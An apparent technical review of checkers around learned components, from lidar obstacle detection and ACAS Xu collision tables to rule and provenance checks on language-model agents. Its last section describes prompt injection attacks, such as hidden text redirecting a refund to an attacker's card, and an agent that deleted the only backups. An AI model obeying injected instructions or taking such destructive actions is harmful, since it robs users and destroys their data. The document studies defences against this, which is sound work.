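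The checker uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar on the roof sends out laser beams at different angles and measures how far each one travels. For each two neighbouring beams, one above the other, the algorithm computes the slope of the line between the points they hit. This slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

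For example, suppose the lidar is 2 metres above the road and an upright obstacle stands 50 metres away. A beam pointing 2.3° downwards hits the road just in front of the obstacle. The next two beams, at 2.0° and 1.7°, reach the obstacle at heights of 25 and 52 centimetres, so both hit it if it is at least 52 centimetres tall. The slope then changes from 0° on the road to some intermediate angle, and then to 90° on the obstacle. These two changes add up to 90°, so at least one must be 45° or more. That is well above the 10° threshold, so the algorithm must detect the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection requires the angle to meet a further condition.

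The proof gives a minimum height for each distance, and with it a safe speed. If the system can detect every relevant obstacle within a stopping distance D, brakes at a and takes L seconds to react, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For obstacles at least 75 centimetres tall, a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues get a speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) with their simulated lidar. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres.

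Their own measurements suggest that L was too low. In the worst case, obstacle detection took 38 milliseconds and the remaining steps about 10, not counting time spent waiting for sensor data. Using 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

While the car drives, the checker compares the obstacles that Depth Clustering finds with those the neural network detects. If the network has missed one and the car could hit it, the checker applies the brakes. Otherwise the learned system stays in control.

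### Tests of the lidar check

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper from the same project, tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars, with 98,224 labelled obstacles. Of these, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the lidar to see the road in front of them. According to an automatic comparison, the algorithm detected 7,402 of the 7,565. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

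This is a strong result, but the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames, so the 7,565 obstacles are not independent tests. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves.

Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the neural network's output. At speeds below 17.71 m/s, the checker did as well as a car that braked from the start, so its only collisions were ones that braking could not have prevented. Above that speed, it had more collisions than the car that braked from the start, as expected.

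The guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. The woman in Tempe was walking into the car's path, so the proof would not have applied to her, though the checker might still have braked.
- It covers the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps that group points and remove false alarms have no proof yet, and a mistake there could discard a real obstacle.
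- It assumes that the laser beams return. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues divide the lidar's range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog. A range of 100 metres shrinks to 10 in haze, which lowers the safe speed to about 12 m/s. In dense fog it shrinks to 1 metre, and no beam even reaches the road, so the proof no longer applies.

The checker also acts only on missed obstacles. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the neural network detects it, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this because the checker can't judge whether swerving or stopping would cause a worse accident.

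*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the proof from cars to air taxis. The adapted proof covers any obstacle that two consecutive laser points hit, as long as conditions such as those on range and minimum size are met.

### Letting the guard use some learned perception

Perception Simplex often brakes for harmless objects because it has no information about lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the checker use the lane boundaries that the neural network detects. When the network misses an obstacle, the checker still brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator if the obstacle is in the next lane, and it ignores anything further away.

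They tested each system in 10 simulated runs per situation, after making the neural network miss a parked obstacle:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 collisions | 10 runs completed |
| Perception Simplex | 10 safe stops | 1 run completed |
| With learned lane detection | 10 safe stops | 7 runs completed |

In a separate test, the checker reported the missed obstacle to the planning software, which could then plan a new route. The car finished without an emergency stop in 29 of 39 runs.

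The improvement depends on correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like a car with faulty brakes, so this dependence does not weaken the original guarantee. They prove this for cases where only obstacle detection fails. They also forbid the checker from using anything the obstacle detector depends on, because a fault in a shared dependency could disable both.

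When lane and obstacle detection fail together, however, the new design is riskier. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one when the checker doesn't guard against it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the checker. The probability of an accident is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new design. The increase can be large, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%.

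Such double failures could also be more common than a reader would expect from the word "independent". In the experiment, one end-to-end network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar road might affect both outputs.

### Testing a classifier with simple facts

A checker for traffic signs can use facts about the signs themselves. A stop sign is an octagon, and in many countries no other sign is. There, the network's label must be "stop" if and only if the sign's outline has eight sides. A short geometric program can trace the outline and count the sides.

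The second rule helps defend against attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby note that small images stuck on a traffic sign can make a classifier misread it. If stickers make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the checker raises an alarm because the sign still has eight sides. To avoid the alarm, an attacker would also have to disguise the sign's outline.

The rules test only part of what makes a reading correct. Where speed-limit signs are round, a network that reads 30 as 80 passes, because both signs have the same shape. The checker also needs a region of the image to examine, so it cannot catch a sign that the network failed to locate. It can also raise false alarms. A stop sign facing oncoming traffic is also an octagon from behind, and a car that brakes for it may cause a rear-end collision. The rules would need changing for Japan, where stop signs are triangles.

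Suppose a network misreads 20 of 1,000 stop signs, and the outline program recognises the octagon in 95% of all cases. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, the outline program would catch about 19 of the 20. But if snow covers half of the misread signs, it probably hides their outlines as well, and the program might catch only 9 or 10.

Other facts concern movement. Kang and colleagues' model assertions flag a car that vanishes from a video and soon returns. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building the whole perception system around such expectations, so that it constantly predicts what the sensors should show next and looks again when a prediction is badly wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, a slower process could infer that something undetected, such as a white truck against bright clouds, may be blocking the view. The car could then slow down or change lanes before identifying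 the truck. Much of this system would still use machine learning, so they expect it to reduce the demands on an assured backup but not to remove the need for one.

### Monitoring activity inside the network

A third kind of check tests whether the network's internal values, or activations, resemble those from training. It can't determine whether the activations are correct.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, treat each neuron in a late layer as either on (a value above zero) or off. After training, they run the training images through the network and store the on-off pattern of every correctly classified image in a separate list for each label. When the network labels a new image "7", the monitor checks the list for 7 and raises a warning if the image's pattern isn't there.

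An exact match is often too strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ in a few neurons. If the list contains 001, allowing one difference adds 101, 011 and 000. Cheng and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a network that misread 1.19% of them. For 10,000 images, their percentages work out as follows:

| Differences allowed | Warnings | Errors caught (of 119) | Miss rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
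|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 31% | 684 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 63% | 157 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 84% | 41 | 0.4% |

The monitor's strictest setting catches most errors, but nearly nine out of ten of its warnings are false. At the loosest setting, the monitor rarely issues warnings and misses five out of six errors.

A monitor for stop signs did better. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. With no differences allowed, the monitor gave 79 warnings, of which 8 were correct. With three allowed, it gave 11 warnings, of which 6 were correct. Allowing three differences therefore removed 66 false alarms and missed only two of the errors caught before, though the counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about other signs.

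Later versions reduce false alarms in other ways. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) calculates which patterns could result from small changes to the training data and accepts all of them. In a test with a vehicle on a track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness, ice or a construction site, about as well as before. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that selects neurons whose values always fall on the same side of zero for a given label, and warns when too many of them leave their usual range.

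Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning from their monitor is always true in the sense that the pattern is missing from the list. This makes the monitor easier to certify than a second neural network. But a familiar pattern doesn't prove that the label is right. A network can confuse two objects because it has learned to treat them alike, and their patterns will then look normal.

Missed objects are even harder to catch. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trains a small network to recognise from a lidar detector's activations when the detector has missed something. The network's input is five statistics for each channel of the detector, such as the average and the maximum, taken over four frames covering 1.5 seconds. In 918 of the 6,019 test frames, the detector had missed at least one road user in the area ahead.

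| Share of these frames that the monitor catches | Share of other frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor would catch about 872 of the 918 frames but raise about 3,870 false alarms. Only 18% of its alarms would be correct, slightly more than the 15% it would get by raising an alarm on every frame. A car that braked at every alarm would make little progress. Using the detector's own confidence scores worked worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects detected with high confidence.

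Using several frames helped a little; with a single frame, the false-alarm rate at the 95% setting was 81.8%. The monitor's final step takes only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, rather than as a safety mechanism in its own right. Because it is itself a trained network, it would count as an unassured guard even if its error rates were much lower.

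## Learned parts inside algorithms with guaranteed results

A monitor like TRIM has to estimate, frame by frame, when a network is wrong. For some learned components, engineers can find this out before deployment, because the possible inputs are few or the correct answers are already stored. They can then put the learned component inside a conventional algorithm, instead of putting a checker around it as usual. The algorithm either uses the component only where it has been proved correct, or treats its output as advice that can do only limited harm.

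### Replacing the ACAS Xu tables

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses one of five advisories every second: no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed a score in advance for every advisory at each point on a grid of possible encounters, and stored the scores in a table. Each grid point combines the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

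The table is too big for most aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts even a heavily reduced version at about 4 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has half a gigabyte of memory. *Reluplex* (2017) describes 45 small neural networks that approximate the reduced table in less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a dangerous output in a situation they don't cover.

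Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore kept part of the table. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the range of inputs into cells whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each cell, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could output anywhere in the cell.
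4. If all of these are on the list, the cell passes. If not, store the cell together with its part of the table.
5. In flight, look up the current cell. Use the table if the cell is among the stored ones, and the network otherwise.

If the table gives "strong left" at every corner of a cell, the network must output "strong left" throughout the cell. If the table gives "strong left" at some corners and "weak left" at others, the network may output either one anywhere in the cell, because the boundary between the two runs through it. In 87% of cells the table gives a single advisory, which the network must output.

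A fast tool called DeepPoly runs first. It overestimates the range of the network's outputs, so it can prove that a cell passes but not that it fails. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and slower, exact tools then took two to three days on the cells it hadn't proved. Any cell that no tool can settle goes into the stored table, so an unfinished proof takes up memory but doesn't make the aircraft less safe.

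Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds, which left 304,000 cells. Slides by a co-author, Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, give the share of cells proved for several sets of networks, and also cover the full range of speeds:

| Networks | 304,000 cells, fixed speeds | 36.8 million cells, all speeds |
|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 84% in 5 days | More than a year needed |
| Those with the highest share proved | 94% in 17 hours | 93.4% in 29 days |
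| Those quickest to verify | 92% in 26 minutes | 92.9% in 3 days |

At fixed speeds, the stored cells need little memory. Two corners describe a cell and take 24 bytes, so even the original networks' 49,000 unproved cells would fit in about 1.2 megabytes. At all speeds, the best networks leave 2.4 million cells unproved. At 40 bytes each, these cells take about 97 megabytes, which is more than 30 times the size of the networks but still fits in a flight computer.

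### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues check the network without proof tools. They round each sensor reading to the nearest grid point, so the network only receives inputs from a finite list, and they run it on all of them in advance. Wherever the network's advisory differs from the table's, they store the table's advisory. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed this rounding to make verification easier.

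They also trained and tested the networks on the same complete table. The aim was for the networks to memorise the table, since it contains every input that can occur. Testing on the training data is normally a serious mistake, because a network can memorise that data and then fail on anything new.

They tested the method on two simplified, open-source systems similar to those in the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. One gives horizontal advisories and the other gives vertical ones.

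| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined systems always give the table's advisory at the grid points, and each decision takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Between grid points, the guarantee is weaker than the one for whole cells, because the outcome depends on the rounding.

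Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the ACAS X table needs. That comparison overstates the savings, because their simplified systems have far fewer grid points. A plain list that stores only the best advisory for each grid point, in one byte, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. It would give exactly the same advisories as the networks with their corrections, in less memory. A more compact format could shrink the vertical system's networks and corrections to an estimated 20 MiB, but the plain list could be compressed too.

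In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the ACAS Xu tables themselves. A binary decision diagram works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input, with identical branches merged. Neighbouring encounters usually call for the same advisory, so many branches merge. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and every advisory stays the same. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the costs, but an uncompressed table without them would still take about 94 megabytes.

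Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the original 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the right advisory was "no manoeuvre", but only 57% to 70% of the time when the aircraft had to turn. Most encounters need no manoeuvre, so an average over all of them obscures the higher error rate when a turn is needed.

The diagrams are exact, small and, on average, faster than the networks in all of Boniol and colleagues' tests, so the networks are hard to justify for an encounter with one other aircraft. But when several aircraft are nearby, ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each of them, and the diagrams don't store costs. Adding the costs would make the diagrams much larger.

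Whichever method engineers use, they prove only agreement with the table, which may itself be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the table against ten safety properties that the Reluplex researchers had proposed for the networks. Four of the ten fail in at least one of the five tables, including some that those researchers had proved for particular networks.

### Searching near a predicted position

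Databases keep records in order of a key, such as a customer number, and use an index to find a record's position. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) proposes training a model to predict the position from the key. The prediction is often slightly off, so a conventional search around the predicted position then finds the record.

Suppose a list holds the keys 3, 8, 12, 21, 24 and 33 in positions 1 to 6, and the model predicts a key's position by dividing the key by 5 and rounding. Its predictions are 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7. The predictions for 12 and 33 are off by one and the rest are right, so the index stores 1 as its error bound. To find 12, the program takes the predicted position, 2, and searches positions 1 to 3.

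The index also gives the right answer for keys that aren't in the list. For 15, the model predicts position 3, and positions 2 to 4 hold 8, 12 and 21. If 15 were in the list, it would be within one place of its predicted position, so the program can stop and report that it is missing. Engineers only have to run the model once on every stored key and record the largest error, and they don't have to understand how the model works.

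With 100 million keys, a binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, takes about 27 steps. If a model predicts the key's position and is never off by more than 100 places, the search takes about 8. A single model is rarely that accurate, so *The Case for Learned Index Structures* uses models in stages. The first narrows the position down to about 10,000 places and picks a second model, trained only on that part of the data, which narrows it down to about 100. If a model were useless, its error bound would be so large that the program would have to search the whole list, which takes 27 steps.

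The bound holds only for the data it was measured on. If someone adds the key 1 to the short list, every other key moves up one place. The key 12 is then in position 4, two places from its prediction, and a search with the old bound would miss it. The index has to update the bound or the model after such changes. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) found that learned indexes can outperform well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets, but it tested in-memory data that didn't change.

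### A filter with a backup

A Bloom filter is a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set, for example whether a web address is on a list of harmful sites. To add an address, a program uses fixed formulas to compute several positions in a long row of bits, and sets those bits to 1. To test an address, it computes the positions again and checks whether all the bits are 1. They always are for a listed address, so the filter never reports one as absent (a false negative). It does report some unlisted addresses as present (false positives), because other addresses may have set the same bits.

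A learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of an ordinary Bloom filter. The classifier scores each address, and the learned filter reports any address that scores above a threshold as listed. The classifier alone would let some harmful sites through, so engineers run it on the whole list beforehand and put every address that scores below the threshold into the ordinary filter as a backup.

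Suppose the list contains A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. Only D goes into the backup.

| Address | On the list | Score | Backup filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | Not needed | Listed |
| D | Yes | 0.2 | Match | Listed |
| E | No | 0.6 | Not needed | Listed (false positive) |
| F | No | 0.1 | No match | Not listed |

A listed address either scores above the threshold or is in the backup, which has no false negatives. So the combination has no false negatives either, however bad the classifier is.

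The classifier is meant to save memory. For a million addresses and a false-positive rate of 2%, an ordinary filter needs about 1 megabyte. Suppose the classifier recognises half of the listed addresses and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. A backup filter for the remaining half, also with a 1% false-positive rate, needs about 0.6 megabytes, and the combined rate is again about 2%. The learned filter is therefore smaller only if the classifier needs less than 0.4 megabytes.

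False positives have no such guarantee. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) points out that their rate depends on both the list and the addresses people look up. If users start visiting sites of a kind that the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of the time, the combined rate rises to about 11%, while an ordinary filter's rate would stay at 2%.

### Following a forecast at limited risk

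The remaining designs deal with decisions that depend on future events, where nobody can check a prediction in advance. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) uses the standard example of a skier who can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, but doesn't know how many days the season will last. If it lasts x days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of x and b. A company faces the same problem when it chooses between renting cloud servers and buying its own.

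Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. The skier then never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. With a forecast of y days, the obvious rule is to buy at once if y is at least b and otherwise to keep renting. This rule is ideal when the forecast is right, but when it is wrong, the skier can overpay without limit. If skis cost 100 and the forecast is 50 days, a skier who skis for 1,000 days pays 1,000 instead of 100.

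Kumar and colleagues' rule uses the forecast only to move the day of purchase. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast:

- If y is at least b, buy at the start of day λb.
- If y is less than b, buy at the start of day b/λ.

Both days are rounded up to whole numbers, but the argument is easier to follow if they are already whole. A skier who buys at the start of day k has paid k − 1 in rent, so the total is k − 1 + b. If the season ends before day k, the total is x.

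Suppose first that the forecast is right. In a season of at least b days, the skier buys on day λb and pays λb − 1 + b, which is less than 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost, b. In a shorter season, the skier never buys and pays x, which is the lowest possible cost.

If the forecast is wrong, there are again two cases:

- The forecast was long but the season is short. The worst season ends on day λb, just after the purchase. The skier has paid less than λb + b, when renting would have cost λb. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 + 1/λ.
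- The forecast was short but the season is long. The skier pays at most b/λ − 1 + b, when buying at once would have cost b. Dividing again gives a ratio below 1 + 1/λ.

With b = 100 and λ = ½, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200:

| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
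| Under 100 days | 80 days | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The forecast doesn't have to be exact. A forecast of 300 days for a season of 120 does no harm, because both are above 100.

With λ = ½, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and 3 times if it is wrong, compared with 2 times under the rule that ignores forecasts. So the skier gives up some worst-case protection for a better result when the forecast is right. With λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 11. Choosing the day of purchase at random, with carefully set probabilities, lowers both limits. For b = 100 and λ = ½, the skier's average cost is then at most about 1.27 times the lowest possible with an exact forecast and 2.61 times with a bad one. For skiers who face many seasons, *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows how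 to adjust λ while the forecasting model is still learning.

Kumar and colleagues apply the same idea to a processor that must run a set of jobs without knowing how long each will take. The conventional method, round robin, gives all unfinished jobs equal time, and the sum of their finishing times is at most twice the minimum. Their algorithm spends a share λ of the processor's time on the job predicted to be shortest, and the rest on round robin. Round robin then runs at 1 − λ of its normal speed, so the sum is at most 2/(1 − λ) times the minimum even if every prediction is wrong. If the predictions are right, it is at most 1/λ times the minimum. With λ = 0.8, these limits are 10 and 1.25 times the minimum.

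### What these designs need

All of these designs start from a conventional method that already works, much as Sha's sorting example starts from BubbleSort. ACAS Xu starts from its table, the learned index from binary search, and the learned Bloom filter from an ordinary Bloom filter. The learned component only makes the result smaller, faster or less resource-intensive. Engineers can't build a pedestrian detector this way because nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible photograph of a road.

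Users also have to be able to tolerate the worst case. For ACAS Xu, engineers find out how bad it is before flight, because a poor network leaves so many exceptions that the stored table no longer fits in memory. A company finds out about a bad forecast only later, when it gets the bill for its servers. It might accept occasionally paying three times the minimum, but if it relies on the same forecasting model in every department, it could have to pay that much in all of them at once.

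## Checking the actions and outputs of language models

A conventional program can check some of what a language model does when writing software or answering customers' questions, but it cannot replace the model.

Many language models now work as agents, which use tools to do things such as look up an order, issue a refund or delete a file. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format containing the tool's name and values such as an order number and an amount. A conventional program can check the tool call against rules before the tool runs. The program can't check medical advice written in ordinary sentences this way unless something first translates the advice into a form it can process.

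### One tool call from start to finish

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give the example of a customer who asks a shop's agent to exchange an item. An attacker has hidden an instruction in text that the agent will read, telling it to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card. This attack is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and may obey commands in either. The checker, LeanGuard, handles the exchange as follows:

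1. The agent obeys the hidden instruction and outputs a call for the exchange, with the attacker's card as the payment method.
2. LeanGuard intercepts the call and looks up the order and the customer's account in the shop's database. The attacker's text claims that the customer has already approved, but LeanGuard doesn't accept such text as evidence.
3. It denies the call, because the card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.
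4. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint, and asks the customer.
5. The customer confirms on a separate screen. The confirmation covers one exact call and works only once.
6. The agent outputs a corrected call. LeanGuard permits it and records it before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat the exchange if the reply gets lost.

The shop's policy can contain three kinds of rules. A permit allows a type of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action. A call goes ahead only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies and no rule produces an error. The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule forbids a refund if the order's status is "refunded", and the database returns no status. A program that only checked whether the status was "refunded" would pay the refund, but LeanGuard treats the missing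 status as an error and denies the call.

Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as a rule that the agent must look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that LeanGuard's decisions match the mathematical meaning of the rules for every possible history of calls.

Commercial checkers work in a similar way. Rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud company AWS, either permit or forbid requests. A rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it, and Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that applies Cedar rules at a gateway between agents and their tools, outside the agents' own code. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that engineers should treat the language model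 as an untrusted actor.

Sometimes a checker should ask a person to decide. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response. One rule applies to money transfers, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member, and requires the user to confirm the transfer if not. A user can send $100 to a son called Bob without interruption, but has to confirm a transfer to a new colleague called Bob. The response can also be to stop, to perform a fixed action or to have the language model re-examine its plan, though the last relies on the learned component again.

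### How the rules performed in tests

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. By their count, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 didn't contain the requested flaw, so the rules missed at most 31. Of those 31, 22 were in a single category, programs that leak secrets through side channels such as their running time. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about 17% of the alarms were false.

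In tests on a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took a few milliseconds, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the results are weak evidence that such rules would stop dangers nobody has described.

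Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The first test simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The agents carried out at least 33 calls that broke the formal rules without LeanGuard, and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% when its denials included an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. When the denials included no explanation, the agents completed 68.9% and often repeated the same forbidden call. Two of the formal rules were stricter than the companies' written policies, and these rules alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped.

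The second test used deliberate attacks. In a direct attack the user gives the agent a malicious instruction, and in an indirect one the instruction is in something the agent reads.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The last row shows the drawback of this protection. In this test, LeanGuard let agents read records but not change them, so it also blocked most legitimate work. Telephone customers' tasks rarely required changes, so agents still completed about 75% of the ordinary ones, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

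A denied call usually has no fallback and doesn't happen. Sankar and colleagues also tried searching for a similar call that the rules permit, much like the filters that change a controller's action as little as possible. They replayed 252 denials caused by wrong values in the call, and the search found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. But a permitted call isn't always the one the customer wants, and no agent has yet used the search while working.

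LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop harm in the agent's replies. In customer service and travel, attacks aimed at the reply text still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without LeanGuard. Some medical attacks, such as getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, succeeded in 21% to 37% of cases.

A tool call can also be disastrous without breaking any rule. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) describe an agent that has to free disk space on a database server. It finds a folder called "/backups/active/", takes "active" to mean that the backups are still being written, and deletes the contents. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to delete files, but the folder holds the only usable restore points. A rule protecting the folder would have prevented this, if someone had thought of it beforehand. He and Yu have a committee of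 language models judge such actions instead.

### Tracking where data came from

The safety of an action can depend on where its inputs came from. An email to an unfamiliar address is probably fine if the user typed the address, but suspicious if the agent found it on a web page.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a defense against prompt injection. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can't call any tools. A conventional program runs the plan and labels each value with its origin and with who may receive it.

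Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. The plan is to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the inbox to a stranger has no effect, because the plan already exists and the email can't add a step to it. An attacker could still replace the account number, but the number is labeled as coming from an email, so a rule can require the user to confirm any payment to such an account.

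*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. If a sandbox allows outgoing email, an injected prompt can still send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks the origin of the data in each tool call. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python. Python variables can change type while a program runs, for example, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. Older research languages such as FlowCaml can enforce limits on that flow before a program starts.

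CaMeL also can't check whether the untrusted text is true. If the plumber's invoice is for work that was never done, the data flow still follows the rules. The method works poorly when a user wants an email to determine the steps, as in "do everything on the list my manager sent".

### Testing answers against a written policy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers by translating them into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works. Language models first translate a company's policy into logical rules, which people can correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into logic too. A solver, a conventional program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then tests whether the answer follows from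 the rules.

Their example is a park that charges $50, with 25% off in the low season. Seniors get a further 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value, but then the senior discount is only 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. The solver finds two cases:

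| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Money spent, including $9 for the credits | $32.50 | $32.13 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The chatbot's answer is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it doesn't follow from the policy. Two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 had accepted it as correct. The service labels an answer "valid" only if it is true in every case the rules allow.

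The solver's reasoning is exact, but the translation may be wrong. The service therefore has three language models translate each answer, and by default it requires all three translations to agree. An and colleagues tested this on 563 question-answer pairs, three times each, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand. This gave 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about answers the service should have rejected.

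| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations that agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) |
| Solver, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) |
| Language models as judges, three that agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) |

An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4% for the first method. They calculate this by dividing the 10 wrong approvals by all 1,689 decisions and subtracting the result from one. By this measure, a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. About one in 18 of the 179 answers that the service approved was wrong.

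AWS's advertising is more misleading. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In this test, the service detected about 15% of the correct responses, and 42.4% of its decisions overall were right.

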